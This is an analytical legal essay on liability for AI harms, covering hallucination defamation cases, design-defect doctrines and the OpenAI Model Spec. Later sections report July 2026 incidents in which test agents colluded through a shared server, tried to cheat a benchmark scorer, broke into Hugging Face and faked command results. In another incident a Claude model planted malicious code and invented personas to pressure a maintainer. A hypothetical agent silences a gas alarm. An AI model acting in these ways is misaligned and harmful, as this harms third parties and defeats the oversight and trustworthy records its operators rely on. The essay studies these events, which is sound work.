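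*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out three separate reasons why OpenAI won. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he had no recoverable damages. The warnings counted heavily towards the first. A notice below the text box said that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", according to an OpenAI filing published by Law360. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things.

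Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT because it knew ChatGPT would sometimes hallucinate. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability, not negligence. Dori (*Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025) reports that OpenAI offered evidence that it led the industry in reducing errors, while Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently.

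That reasoning applies only partly to product liability. An objection to strict liability has less force there because product liability law sometimes imposes it, but the missing evidence would also hurt a plaintiff who had to identify an alternative design. A better-prepared plaintiff might have pointed to ChatGPT's first reply, which declined to summarise a document it could not read. OpenAI could perhaps have trained the model to keep declining when the user persisted. Four months after the decision, Kalai and colleagues published their argument for rewarding such answers.

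Relying on industry practice also favours the largest company. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman observes that OpenAI in effect sets the standard it has to meet. Tedone doubts that warnings will always matter so much, since people may stop doubting AI answers once they are usually right. Warnings would then be least effective for the rare errors that remain.

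Other courts have been less favourable to developers. In July 2026 Google failed to end activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false AI-generated statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, and Google is challenging the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026).

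### Is a text generator a defective research tool?

Thomson Reuters was not a party in *Farris*. In response to its absence, *When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) proposes the Architectural Defect Doctrine. Under this rule, a company would be strictly liable if it deliberately chose a "stochastic generative architecture", which composes text partly by chance, for high-stakes legal research when a feasible alternative would not fabricate anything.

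The tool must first count as a product. Drug & Device Law (2023), a defence-side blog, argues that the 1998 Restatement limits products to physical things, though Drug & Device Law (2025) acknowledged that the consensus against treating software as a product was shifting. Austin Litle and colleagues rely on cases about Jeppesen's flight charts, which pilots use much as lawyers use legal databases. They also rely on Judge Conway's ruling about Character.AI, which distinguishes design from ideas. That distinction should help them, because inventing quotations is the same fault whatever the quotations are about.

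The type of harm may be a bigger obstacle. American courts generally do not allow strict product liability claims for purely financial losses, such as a lawyer's lost fee. The client's loss is more serious, but he would have to show how the delay and the change of lawyer harmed him.

The doctrine then depends on whether an alternative that fabricates nothing is feasible. There are several candidates, and they prevent different errors.

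| Alternative | Errors it prevents | Errors that remain | What lawyers would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine that only displays passages from real decisions | Invented cases, quotations and summaries | Irrelevant or incomplete results | Automatic drafting |
| A text generator that can only copy quotations from the database | Invented quotations | False accounts of what a court decided | Probably little |
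| A text generator with a second model that checks its summaries | Some false accounts as well | Mistakes that both models make | Speed, and some correct sentences |

Only the search engine comes close to fabricating nothing, and Thomson Reuters could reply that it is a different kind of product, as a soft drink is from whisky. The copying rule is a much better alternative for a plaintiff because it still lets the product draft and would have stopped all three false quotations in Howe's brief. But it would not have stopped the misreported outcome, so it does not meet the doctrine's standard of zero fabrication.

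That standard is too strict in another way, because it ignores the drawbacks of the alternative design, which the risk-utility test weighs. Under the proposed doctrine, a text generator that invented one quotation in a million would be defective if a feasible alternative invented none, even if the alternative were much less useful.

A plaintiff would do better to describe the defect as the lack of a check that the company could have added than to blame the system's randomness. Xu and colleagues' proof covers programs that always give the same answer to the same question, so removing the randomness would not guarantee true answers. And a generator that composes its sentences partly by chance can still quote accurately if another program inserts the quotations.

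Thomson Reuters would also blame the lawyer. The Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must verify every citation whatever tool they use, but it had no reason to consider whether the tool's maker was also responsible. Austin Litle and colleagues would reduce the company's share of the damages because of the lawyer's carelessness but still hold it liable, as the jury did when it weighed the driver's carelessness in *Benavides*. That seems right if the company could foresee that busy lawyers would skip the check, especially if it advertised the tool as reliable.

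Such advertising supports their separate claim for breach of warranty, which looks stronger than their claim under the doctrine. A buyer who relies on a promise of accuracy does not have to show that a better design existed, and warranty law often covers financial loss. Geistfeld would bring product liability closer to warranty law by defining a defect as a malfunction that frustrates consumers' expectations, but would not let sellers disclaim liability. A lawyer who pays for a research tool surely expects its quotations to be real.

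In another pending case, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026 over legal questions that ChatGPT perhaps should not have answered at all. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, a woman who had settled a disability claim showed ChatGPT her lawyer's letters, and it encouraged her distrust of him. She dismissed him and filed dozens of motions that courts found had no legitimate purpose. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* locates the defect in ChatGPT's lack of any mechanism for refusing to give legal advice, while *Built to Blame*, a commentary from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, treats the suit as an example of liability for services. A confidence threshold might not have helped her, since ChatGPT could have been right about the law and still given advice that only a lawyer may give. Refusing all such questions would prevent that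 but would also turn away people who cannot afford a lawyer.

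## The OpenAI Model Spec: is breaking the maker's own rules a defect?

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and has used it to tell them not to give legal or other regulated advice, the kind that only licensed professionals may give. If a model breaks such a rule and somebody is harmed as a result, that person can argue that the product did what its maker had said it should not do. That argument proves a manufacturing defect in a truck axle, but whether it does so for a chatbot depends on whether the Model Spec is a specification in the engineer's sense, complete enough to test against.

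### From detailed rules to five values

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI once aimed to make at least one part of it complete. When it announced an earlier version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it described the rules on harmful requests as "fully covering all the reasons" its models should refuse.

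On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the changes because its models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The Spec is therefore not meant to cover every situation.

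Some of the Spec's rules are still firm enough to test, but they differ in rank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that only OpenAI can set "root-level" rules. A user can explicitly override a user-level principle, and an implied preference is enough to override a guideline. The same reply can therefore break the Spec in one conversation and comply with it in another.

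In October OpenAI moved its rule about controlling side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he also reports the view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The level matters for liability because the person who suffers a side effect is often not the user who waived the rule.

Anthropic calls its comparable document for its Claude models a constitution. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the October update widened the contrast. A court can check a transcript against a rule of action more easily than against a virtue. But courts do judge people by something like character, since the "reasonable person" standard in negligence law describes sensible conduct rather than listing rules. Anthropic's constitution therefore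 looks more like a negligence standard than an engineering drawing.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully follow the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that relies on Reuters. The admission suggests that at least part of the Spec is a goal for future training, unlike a carmaker's drawing of an axle, which normally describes the axles already on sale.

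### Testing models against their makers' rules

Developers knew long before chatbots that training leaves much of a model's behaviour undecided. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained image classifiers repeatedly in the same way, changing only the random starting values. The classifiers scored almost equally on the standard test but differed on stress tests such as blurred or pixelated photographs. Classifiers for a diabetic eye disease also differed on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Many different models could fit the training data and score equally well, and the random starting values determined which one training produced.

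A written list of rules might narrow that choice by adding requirements that the standard test omits. Two 2025 experiments examined how well such lists work.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether companies' models follow the companies' own rules. They took 118 rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, used a language model to write 20 test prompts for each, and collected replies from 16 models. Language models then judged whether each reply followed the rule. In the main comparison, each company's model judged its own replies, which should favour the company. Anthropic's model passed 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent.

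These scores do not measure how often the models break rules in ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts likely to produce both good and bad replies. Google's score is also hard to interpret because the rules behind it date from 2022 and came from Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot.

The averages matter less for the law than how the judges scored some replies to an emergency. In its rules, OpenAI told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to avoid advice that could injure someone if followed badly, and to offer a disclaimer and generic safety tips instead. Some models gave instructions for CPR, and the judges marked those replies as breaches. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording. A court that treated every breach as a defect would have to call those instructions defective, although they could save a life, and might excuse a model that withheld them.

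Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for places where the rules themselves fail. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, but doing exactly what the user asks would mislead the board.

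This produced more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models from four companies answered them, and another model rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the spread of those ratings and found more than 70,000 scenarios in which the models disagreed substantially.

They then checked five OpenAI models against the Spec. Three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the whole document and each reply. In the table, a reply fails if at least two judges called it a breach or ambiguous.

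| 1,000 scenarios sampled from | All five models passed | Some passed, some failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| Those that divided all twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| Those that divided OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues treat the right-hand column as a sign of problems in the Spec. If five quite different replies all fail, perhaps no reply could pass. When they read such cases, they found principles that directly contradicted each other. Shared training could also explain some of these failures, since all five models came from the same company.

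The middle column is more useful to an injured person. If one OpenAI model passes and another fails on the same request, OpenAI could build a model that handles that request correctly. This is some evidence of a reasonable alternative design, though the model that passed might fail on many other requests.

The judges often disagreed about what the rules meant, more than two engineers would when measuring a bolt against a drawing. Any two judges agreed about 70 per cent of the time, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models failed in 9.7 per cent by majority vote, and in 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection was enough.

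Someone must resolve these ambiguities before a model can learn from the rules. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that annotators and training algorithms have a lot of discretion because they must choose between conflicting principles when they rank a model's replies. Part of the design is therefore in those rankings, and an outsider cannot find it by reading the Spec.

Both experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and both came before the October 2026 version of the Spec. The new version may have removed some contradictions, but Mowshowitz points out that its five values often conflict. He also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't help in hard cases.

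### Inferring a flaw from an obvious failure

An injured person may not need the maker's rules to prove a defect. Under the malfunction doctrine, which many American states accept, a jury may infer a defect from an obvious failure without proof of the specific flaw. If a new kettle explodes the first time its owner boils water, the owner doesn't have to find the faulty part but must rule out other likely causes, such as damage after the sale.

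Negligence law has an older rule of the same kind, called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic example, a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who cannot say what the workers did wrong. But barrels rarely fall out of windows when people are careful, so the jury may infer that the defendant was careless. The malfunction doctrine instead lets a jury infer that the product was defective.

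Neither rule decides the case. Each lets the injured person meet the burden of production, which means having enough evidence for a judge to leave the question to the jury. The company can still answer with its own evidence. (The EU's new Product Liability Directive has a comparable presumption for obvious malfunctions.)

Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, applied this reasoning to robots. Casey argued that people can prove fault with circumstantial evidence, as they can any other fact, and that robots make this easier because they record their accidents in detail. This was a reply to the many scholars who thought that negligence and design-defect claims would fail because nobody could find the fault in millions of lines of software.

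His main example is a collision in San Francisco in December 2017. A self-driving car from Cruise, a General Motors company, began to change lanes at 12 mph, then returned to its original lane when a minivan ahead slowed down. The car clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap, and injured his shoulder. The police report blamed Nilsson for passing unsafely. He sued, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. A detailed record of both vehicles' positions could settle much of that dispute without anyone examining the car's code.

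The Tempe crash supports Casey, since investigators could use the car's log to reconstruct the last 5.6 seconds before impact. But the log was so informative partly because everyone knew what the car should have done. With a chatbot, people may have a transcript of every word and still disagree about what it should have written, so an injured person might turn to the maker's published rules after all.

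### Geistfeld's perfection tax

Suppose a court did treat the maker's published aims as the intended design. Geistfeld's July 2026 article explains what would follow.

His argument begins with § 402A, the 1965 rule on strict liability. Lawyers widely assume its drafters had manufacturing defects in mind. The 1998 Restatement relied on that assumption and defined a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, and therefore from what the maker evidently intended. Since almost all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects, the Restatement defined a malfunction the same way, which made the consumer expectations test seem redundant.

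This works for an airbag, which the maker intends to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If it inflates as intended and a passenger is still injured, the airbag has not malfunctioned.

When an AI developer's aim is "do not crash", the developer intends the safe outcome itself. The perfection tax arises because every crash is then a malfunction under the 1998 definition, and the company is strictly liable however careful it was.

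In a hypothetical case, Company A adds a filter that prevents 950 of 1,000 injuries. The other 50 depart from its stated aim, so it pays for all of them. Company B has no filter and never promised one. It causes all 1,000 injuries, but none departs from an aim it stated. People injured by B could still argue that the lack of a filter made its design defective, but unlike A's victims, they would have to prove that the design was defective.

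Building on work by Michael Green, Geistfeld would solve this problem by returning to what he considers the true basis of § 402A, a warranty that the law imposes on sellers. Sellers cannot disclaim this warranty, and it covers injured people who did not buy the product. A product breaches it by malfunctioning in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations. The court would therefore ask whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have received an adequate warning of the remaining danger do not expect perfection, so a crash alone would not prove a malfunction.

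The problem he describes arises only if courts treat a goal as a design, which they may never do. In *Benavides*, Judge Bloom called a similar argument about AI mistakes "specious". OpenAI could also argue that it never intended today's models to match the Spec completely, since it said that they do not.

The remedy also relies heavily on warnings. A company could try to use a warning to achieve what a disclaimer cannot, so much depends on what counts as "adequate". Even a good warning may not reach everyone at risk, such as the two bystanders in *Benavides*. Courts would have to decide whether a bystander's expectations count separately from those of the warned user.

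### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would rely mainly on negligence. Product liability covers things that companies supply to others, but negligence also covers damage a model does while its developer is still using it internally. Because negligence requires an injured person to show what the developer did wrong, Ramakrishnan would add a malfunction doctrine.

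He suggests two tests for when a model has malfunctioned, which courts could adopt separately or together. The first applies when a model behaves much like a human agent and does something that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a person did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. The second applies when a model violates a clear safety expectation of its user or third parties. He thinks both tests would cover a model that encourages a user to kill himself, or that confirms a user's plainly delusional belief that his family is plotting to murder him.

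In either case, the injured person could get the question of breach (whether the developer failed to take reasonable care) to a jury without expert evidence. The jury could still find for the developer. Ramakrishnan considers this more modest than making developers automatically responsible for their models' "torts".

Part of his case is the practical problem that an injured person may obtain a company's documents and still not find an expert willing to explain them to a jury. Most people who understand these models work, or used to work, for the companies that build them, and some former employees still own shares. Independent testing organisations depend on the companies for access to the models.

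The inference may not be sound. *Res ipsa* assumes that this type of accident usually results from carelessness, but a model with hundreds of millions of users may occasionally do something appalling even if its developer was careful. The strength of the inference depends on how much more often this happens when developers are careless. The table uses invented figures to show the chance that a model's developer was careless, given that the model has done something appalling.

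| How much more often careless developers' models do this | If they account for half of all use | If they account for a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as often | 67% | 33% |
| 5 times as often | 83% | 56% |
| 20 times as often | 95% | 83% |

These percentages don't depend on how rare the behaviour is. If carelessness only doubles the rate and most developers are careful, the inference is wrong more often than right. The inference is much stronger for behaviour that ordinary safety training nearly eliminates. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 GPT-4o update shows that a developer's choices can noticeably change a model's conduct, but not how many times carelessness multiplies the rate.

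Many developers have made voluntary commitments to governments to guard against models that commit fraud or similar wrongs. Ramakrishnan argues that they should not now be able to deny having a duty to take such care. This is one way to hold a company to its word without requiring perfection, because the company would owe only reasonable efforts to prevent the harm.

Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are the reporters, the scholars who draft the text, for the American Law Institute's AI liability project. The Institute limits the project to bodily injury and property damage, so it will not cover invented accusations like the one in *Walters*. The Institute chose to write "principles" instead of a Restatement because there were too few court decisions to restate.

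Geistfeld described its progress in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, a podcast recorded in spring 2026. About 60 advisers, including lawyers from the leading AI companies, review the drafts before the Institute's council and members vote on them. He said the whole project will easily take a decade, but courts may cite drafts much earlier.

The reporters' first attempt to separate products from services got a lukewarm reception. Some courts treat complaints about content as concerning a service and complaints about delivery as concerning a product, as Judge Conway did with Character.AI. Geistfeld objects that everything an AI model produces is information, so that distinction is not enough on its own. He said that courts could often ignore the black box. When an agent simply replaces a person, they could compare its behaviour with what a reasonable person would have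 done. He expects the remaining hard cases to need targeted strict liability rules. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also opposes applying strict liability to all AI harms.

### One incident under seven rules

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to run the heating in a block of flats. The agent's maker has published a rule that the agent must never disable a safety device. One night a carbon monoxide alarm stops the boiler from restarting. The agent turns off the alarm and restarts the boiler, and the gas poisons a sleeping tenant. The log records both commands. The maker had run thousands of simulated boiler faults without seeing this behaviour, and had warned the landlord that the agent might on rare occasions change a setting it should not.

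| Approach | What the tenant has to show | Does the maker's careful testing help it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect, with the published rules as the intended design | The agent broke the rule | No |
| Manufacturing defect, with the released model as the intended design | Her landlord's copy differed from the others | It doesn't need to, because she cannot show this |
| Malfunction doctrine | An intact, sound product would not ordinarily do this | Perhaps, if it persuades the jury not to infer a defect |
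| Geistfeld's expectations test | The agent was more dangerous than an adequately warned user would expect | Only by making the warning more accurate |
| Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule | A person who did this would have committed a serious wrong, or it violated a clear safety expectation | Yes, the jury may find that the maker took reasonable care |
| Casey's inference from the record | The log and the circumstances point to carelessness | Yes, as evidence against the inference |
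| Risk-utility test | A feasible change would have prevented more harm than it cost | Not if the change was cheap |

The tenant wins most easily under the first approach and loses under the second. Both use the same definition of a manufacturing defect and differ only in what the court calls the design.

The outcome under Geistfeld's test is harder to predict. The landlord knew that the agent might occasionally change the wrong setting, but such a general warning would lead few people to expect the agent to silence a gas alarm. If the maker had warned specifically about alarms and told the landlord to install a separate one, the agent's conduct might no longer violate a warned user's expectations. The tenant, who never saw the warning, would then bear the consequences of the landlord's choice unless the court also considered her expectations. She might do better under the suggestion Geistfeld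 made on the podcast, since no reasonable caretaker would switch off the alarm.

Under Ramakrishnan's rule, her case almost certainly reaches the jury. A caretaker who knowingly did the same thing could face criminal charges, and nearly everyone expects a heating system to leave gas alarms alone. She could still lose at trial, because thousands of clean simulations are good evidence of care unless her lawyers can show that none of them included an alarm that blocked a restart.

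The risk-utility test may serve her best, even though it requires an alternative design, because the maker could have denied the agent access to the alarm's controls. That restriction is ordinary software, costs little and works whatever the model has learned. She would not need to explain why the agent acted as it did. The published rule against disabling safety devices would also help her by showing that the maker had foreseen the danger, and she could argue that it relied on training when it could have restricted access.

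A lock is not always possible. If the agent had instead told the tenant that her headache was probably flu and that she should go back to bed, no lock could have prevented that advice without also blocking harmless answers. The differences between the other rules would then matter much more.

### Would vaguer rules protect the company?

Suppose the heating company had published only a general instruction to "act with care". The tenant's case under the first approach in the table would be harder to predict, because the agent would not have broken a specific rule and she would have to argue about what care required. Her claims under the other approaches would lose only some evidence of foresight, since they rest on the criminal law, the log, users' expectations or the missing lock.

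Vagueness could even make the company's position worse. Geistfeld's perfection tax applies to aims that describe a safe outcome, which broad values do more than detailed rules. If a company tells its model to recommend emergency services to anyone who reports chest pain, it can show from a transcript that the model did so. Telling the model to "minimise harm" doesn't require it to prevent all harm, but it leaves the company with a much weaker defence when harm occurs.

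Nothing suggests that OpenAI reorganised the Spec to avoid lawsuits. The reason it gave concerns judgement in unfamiliar situations, and Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in practice, with the same absolute prohibitions. Developers also have their own reason to keep rules precise. They use these documents in training, and a model learns less from an instruction that its trainers interpret differently.

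The stronger temptation is to publish less. A company could keep its detailed rules in private instructions to the people who rate its models' replies. Lawyers could usually demand those instructions during a lawsuit, so secrecy would offer limited protection in court, but it would stop outside researchers from checking models against the rules. Zhang and colleagues tested compliance with OpenAI's rules because only OpenAI had published a detailed Spec, so OpenAI was also the only company whose failures they could count. Waymo's detailed recall reports similarly make its failures more visible than those of a rival that reports less.

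Disclosure laws do not yet remove that temptation. California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans, but those plans concern catastrophic risks, not how a chatbot should answer a frightened teenager. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies also have little independent guidance on what a model spec should contain, and offers some.

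Ramakrishnan worries more generally that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that causes harm and did not take reasonable steps to discover and report it. He also suggests they consider penalising a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable company was using. This penalty would give companies less reason to avoid public commitments, because one company's published safeguard could count against a rival that had promised nothing.

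Courts can reduce the penalty for openness without new legislation. In negligence cases, many American courts let a jury hear that a company broke its internal rules but do not treat the breach as proof of carelessness, partly because companies would otherwise set themselves lower standards. The same approach would suit the Model Spec. A jury could treat a rule as evidence that OpenAI had foreseen a danger and thought better behaviour possible. OpenAI could reply that the rule was an aspiration, that it conflicted with another rule, or that breaking it was safer, as with the CPR instructions.

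## The agent incidents of July 2026: what investigations and replays can show

The landlord's heating agent is invented, but in July 2026 real AI agents went just as far outside their instructions. Agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Both incidents left long written records, including the reasoning the models produced as they worked, so investigators could say a lot about what happened. They had more trouble determining whether the behaviour came from a defect or from an unlucky combination of events, which is the question a court would ask.

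### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible, and agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

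Some of the agents found they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that communicated this way, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which escalated on 11 July. Hugging Face locked the last of them out on 13 July. According to KQED, this was days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own testing.

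The agents had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the permitted weakness, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI's version did not check this. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, so they could have scored full marks by submitting them.

### What METR was able to examine

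METR is an independent organisation that tests AI models and investigates incidents. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They estimate this covered just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

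The agreed scope is the main limitation for someone trying to decide whether there was a defect. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that the AI readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One AI reader didn't make clear that a disguised change to a private Hugging Face project was malicious. METR noticed no outright lies but isn't confident that it would have detected them.

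The record was also less reliable than a car's log, because in about 7 per cent of the transcripts agents had faked the results of some of their own commands. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Such faking weakens Casey's argument that robots make fault easier to prove because they record their own accidents.

METR could not rerun the incident. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted afterwards. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either.

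### An unlucky combination, or a warning missed?

The case for a normal accident is stronger here than it was for the Tempe crash. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The attack grew out of impossible tasks the benchmark's developers had included by mistake, a shared server that was not designed to keep its users apart, and a scorer that existed only in the agents' reasoning. One OpenAI researcher added that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may have made them more willing to accept assignments from each other. Each of these factors might have done little harm alone. The coupling was also tight. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

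METR also found that the agents together achieved things that one agent probably could not have. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of success, because the results would help the others. A company that tested its agents one at a time would not see this behavior.

But the timeline weakens the argument that nobody could have known. OpenAI has said its agents were using unapproved message boards in training from May. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to the shared server. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, then switched to a fresh copy of the server and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next afternoon agents were leaving each other messages again.

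The main question is how much of this OpenAI's staff understood at the time. OpenAI presented the chronology in August, and records that look alarming in hindsight may have gone unread in June. METR did not examine how the company responded to the earlier warnings. But by 7 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of a server they shared, and it launched tens of thousands more agents on a replacement server. That is hard to reconcile with Perrow's pure case, in which everyone tries very hard to be safe.

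A court would also have a requirement that engineers can test without knowing anything about how a model thinks, which most disputes about learned systems lack. The requirement was that "agents must not be able to communicate with each other", and the test environment did not meet it.

The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were reading each other's messages, so they are weaker evidence of what the model tends to do than 700 separate observations would be. If the first few had chosen a different target, most of the rest might have followed them. The evidence for a tendency to communicate is stronger, because that behaviour arose several times without copying, while the attack happened once. The agent that founded the main message board did not know that others had started one about five hours earlier, and agents had also used one in June.

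### California's complaint

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

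The figure of 80 incidents could be the most damaging in the case, but how much it matters depends on when the incidents happened and how severe they were. Incidents before July would show that OpenAI had reason to expect another, whereas later ones would show that its repairs were slow. Severity matters because an agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that breaks into a company might both count as a loss of control.

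In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. Xinhua adds that the safeguards include more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data. It presumably meant its own customers, because Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed five of its customers' datasets.

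Other companies have had similar trouble. Anthropic searched its records and identified four incidents in which a configuration error let its models reach the open internet from hacking tests that were supposed to be sealed off. All four involved tests built by the same outside partner. If careful companies keep having the same accident, it may be close to unavoidable with present methods. But this argument has the same weakness as Tesla's point about the 70 other car models, because a whole industry can be careless. The pattern also helps Bonta, since it is harder for a company to call a danger unforeseeable when it is widely known.

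Bonta does not have to prove a defect, because he relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He is asking for court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court that counted misleading statements to individual users could impose far more, but court orders would probably affect OpenAI's conduct more than the penalties would.

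### Harm from a model that nobody sold

Product liability law is difficult to apply to the attack on Hugging Face, even though a company's software damaged a stranger. Section 402A applies to "one who sells any product", and the 1998 Restatement extends this only to other kinds of distribution, such as leasing. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack. It was using the model on its own computers, much as Uber was driving its own experimental car in Tempe.

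GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the attacking agents, was publicly available. But OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking, as is normal in evaluations meant to find out what a model can do. METR thinks the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Hugging Face would therefore be complaining about a version that customers did not receive.

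Negligence has no such gap, as Ramakrishnan points out, so Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care in running its tests. Arguing that the agents acted by themselves would do little to help OpenAI, and some laws now bar that defence. But Hugging Face would have to prove carelessness, and much of the evidence is in OpenAI's files. Courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

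The gap matters more as companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. In such cases, the company's testing has to be compared with the testing a careful company would have done.

### The attack in the British test

AISI detected its own incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI explains in its *Incident Report* that it had set agents a hacking challenge 122 times, using several models, and that in ten runs an agent took unapproved action against real people or organisations. It had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. It had not told them to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

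*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by Anthropic, confirms that Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten, in its 43 runs. In the worst one, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI assistants into helping. In its reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as "personas" who were part of the exercise. AISI (2026) found that the attack caused no real-world harm.

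These runs are informative because AISI had repeated the same challenge many times. Nine failures in 43 runs is a rate of 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 per cent. The other models had one failure in 79 runs. If all the models had been equally prone to this failure, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. The incident was therefore not pure chance, though the worst run may still have been an extreme case of a more common problem.

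### Replaying the decisive moment

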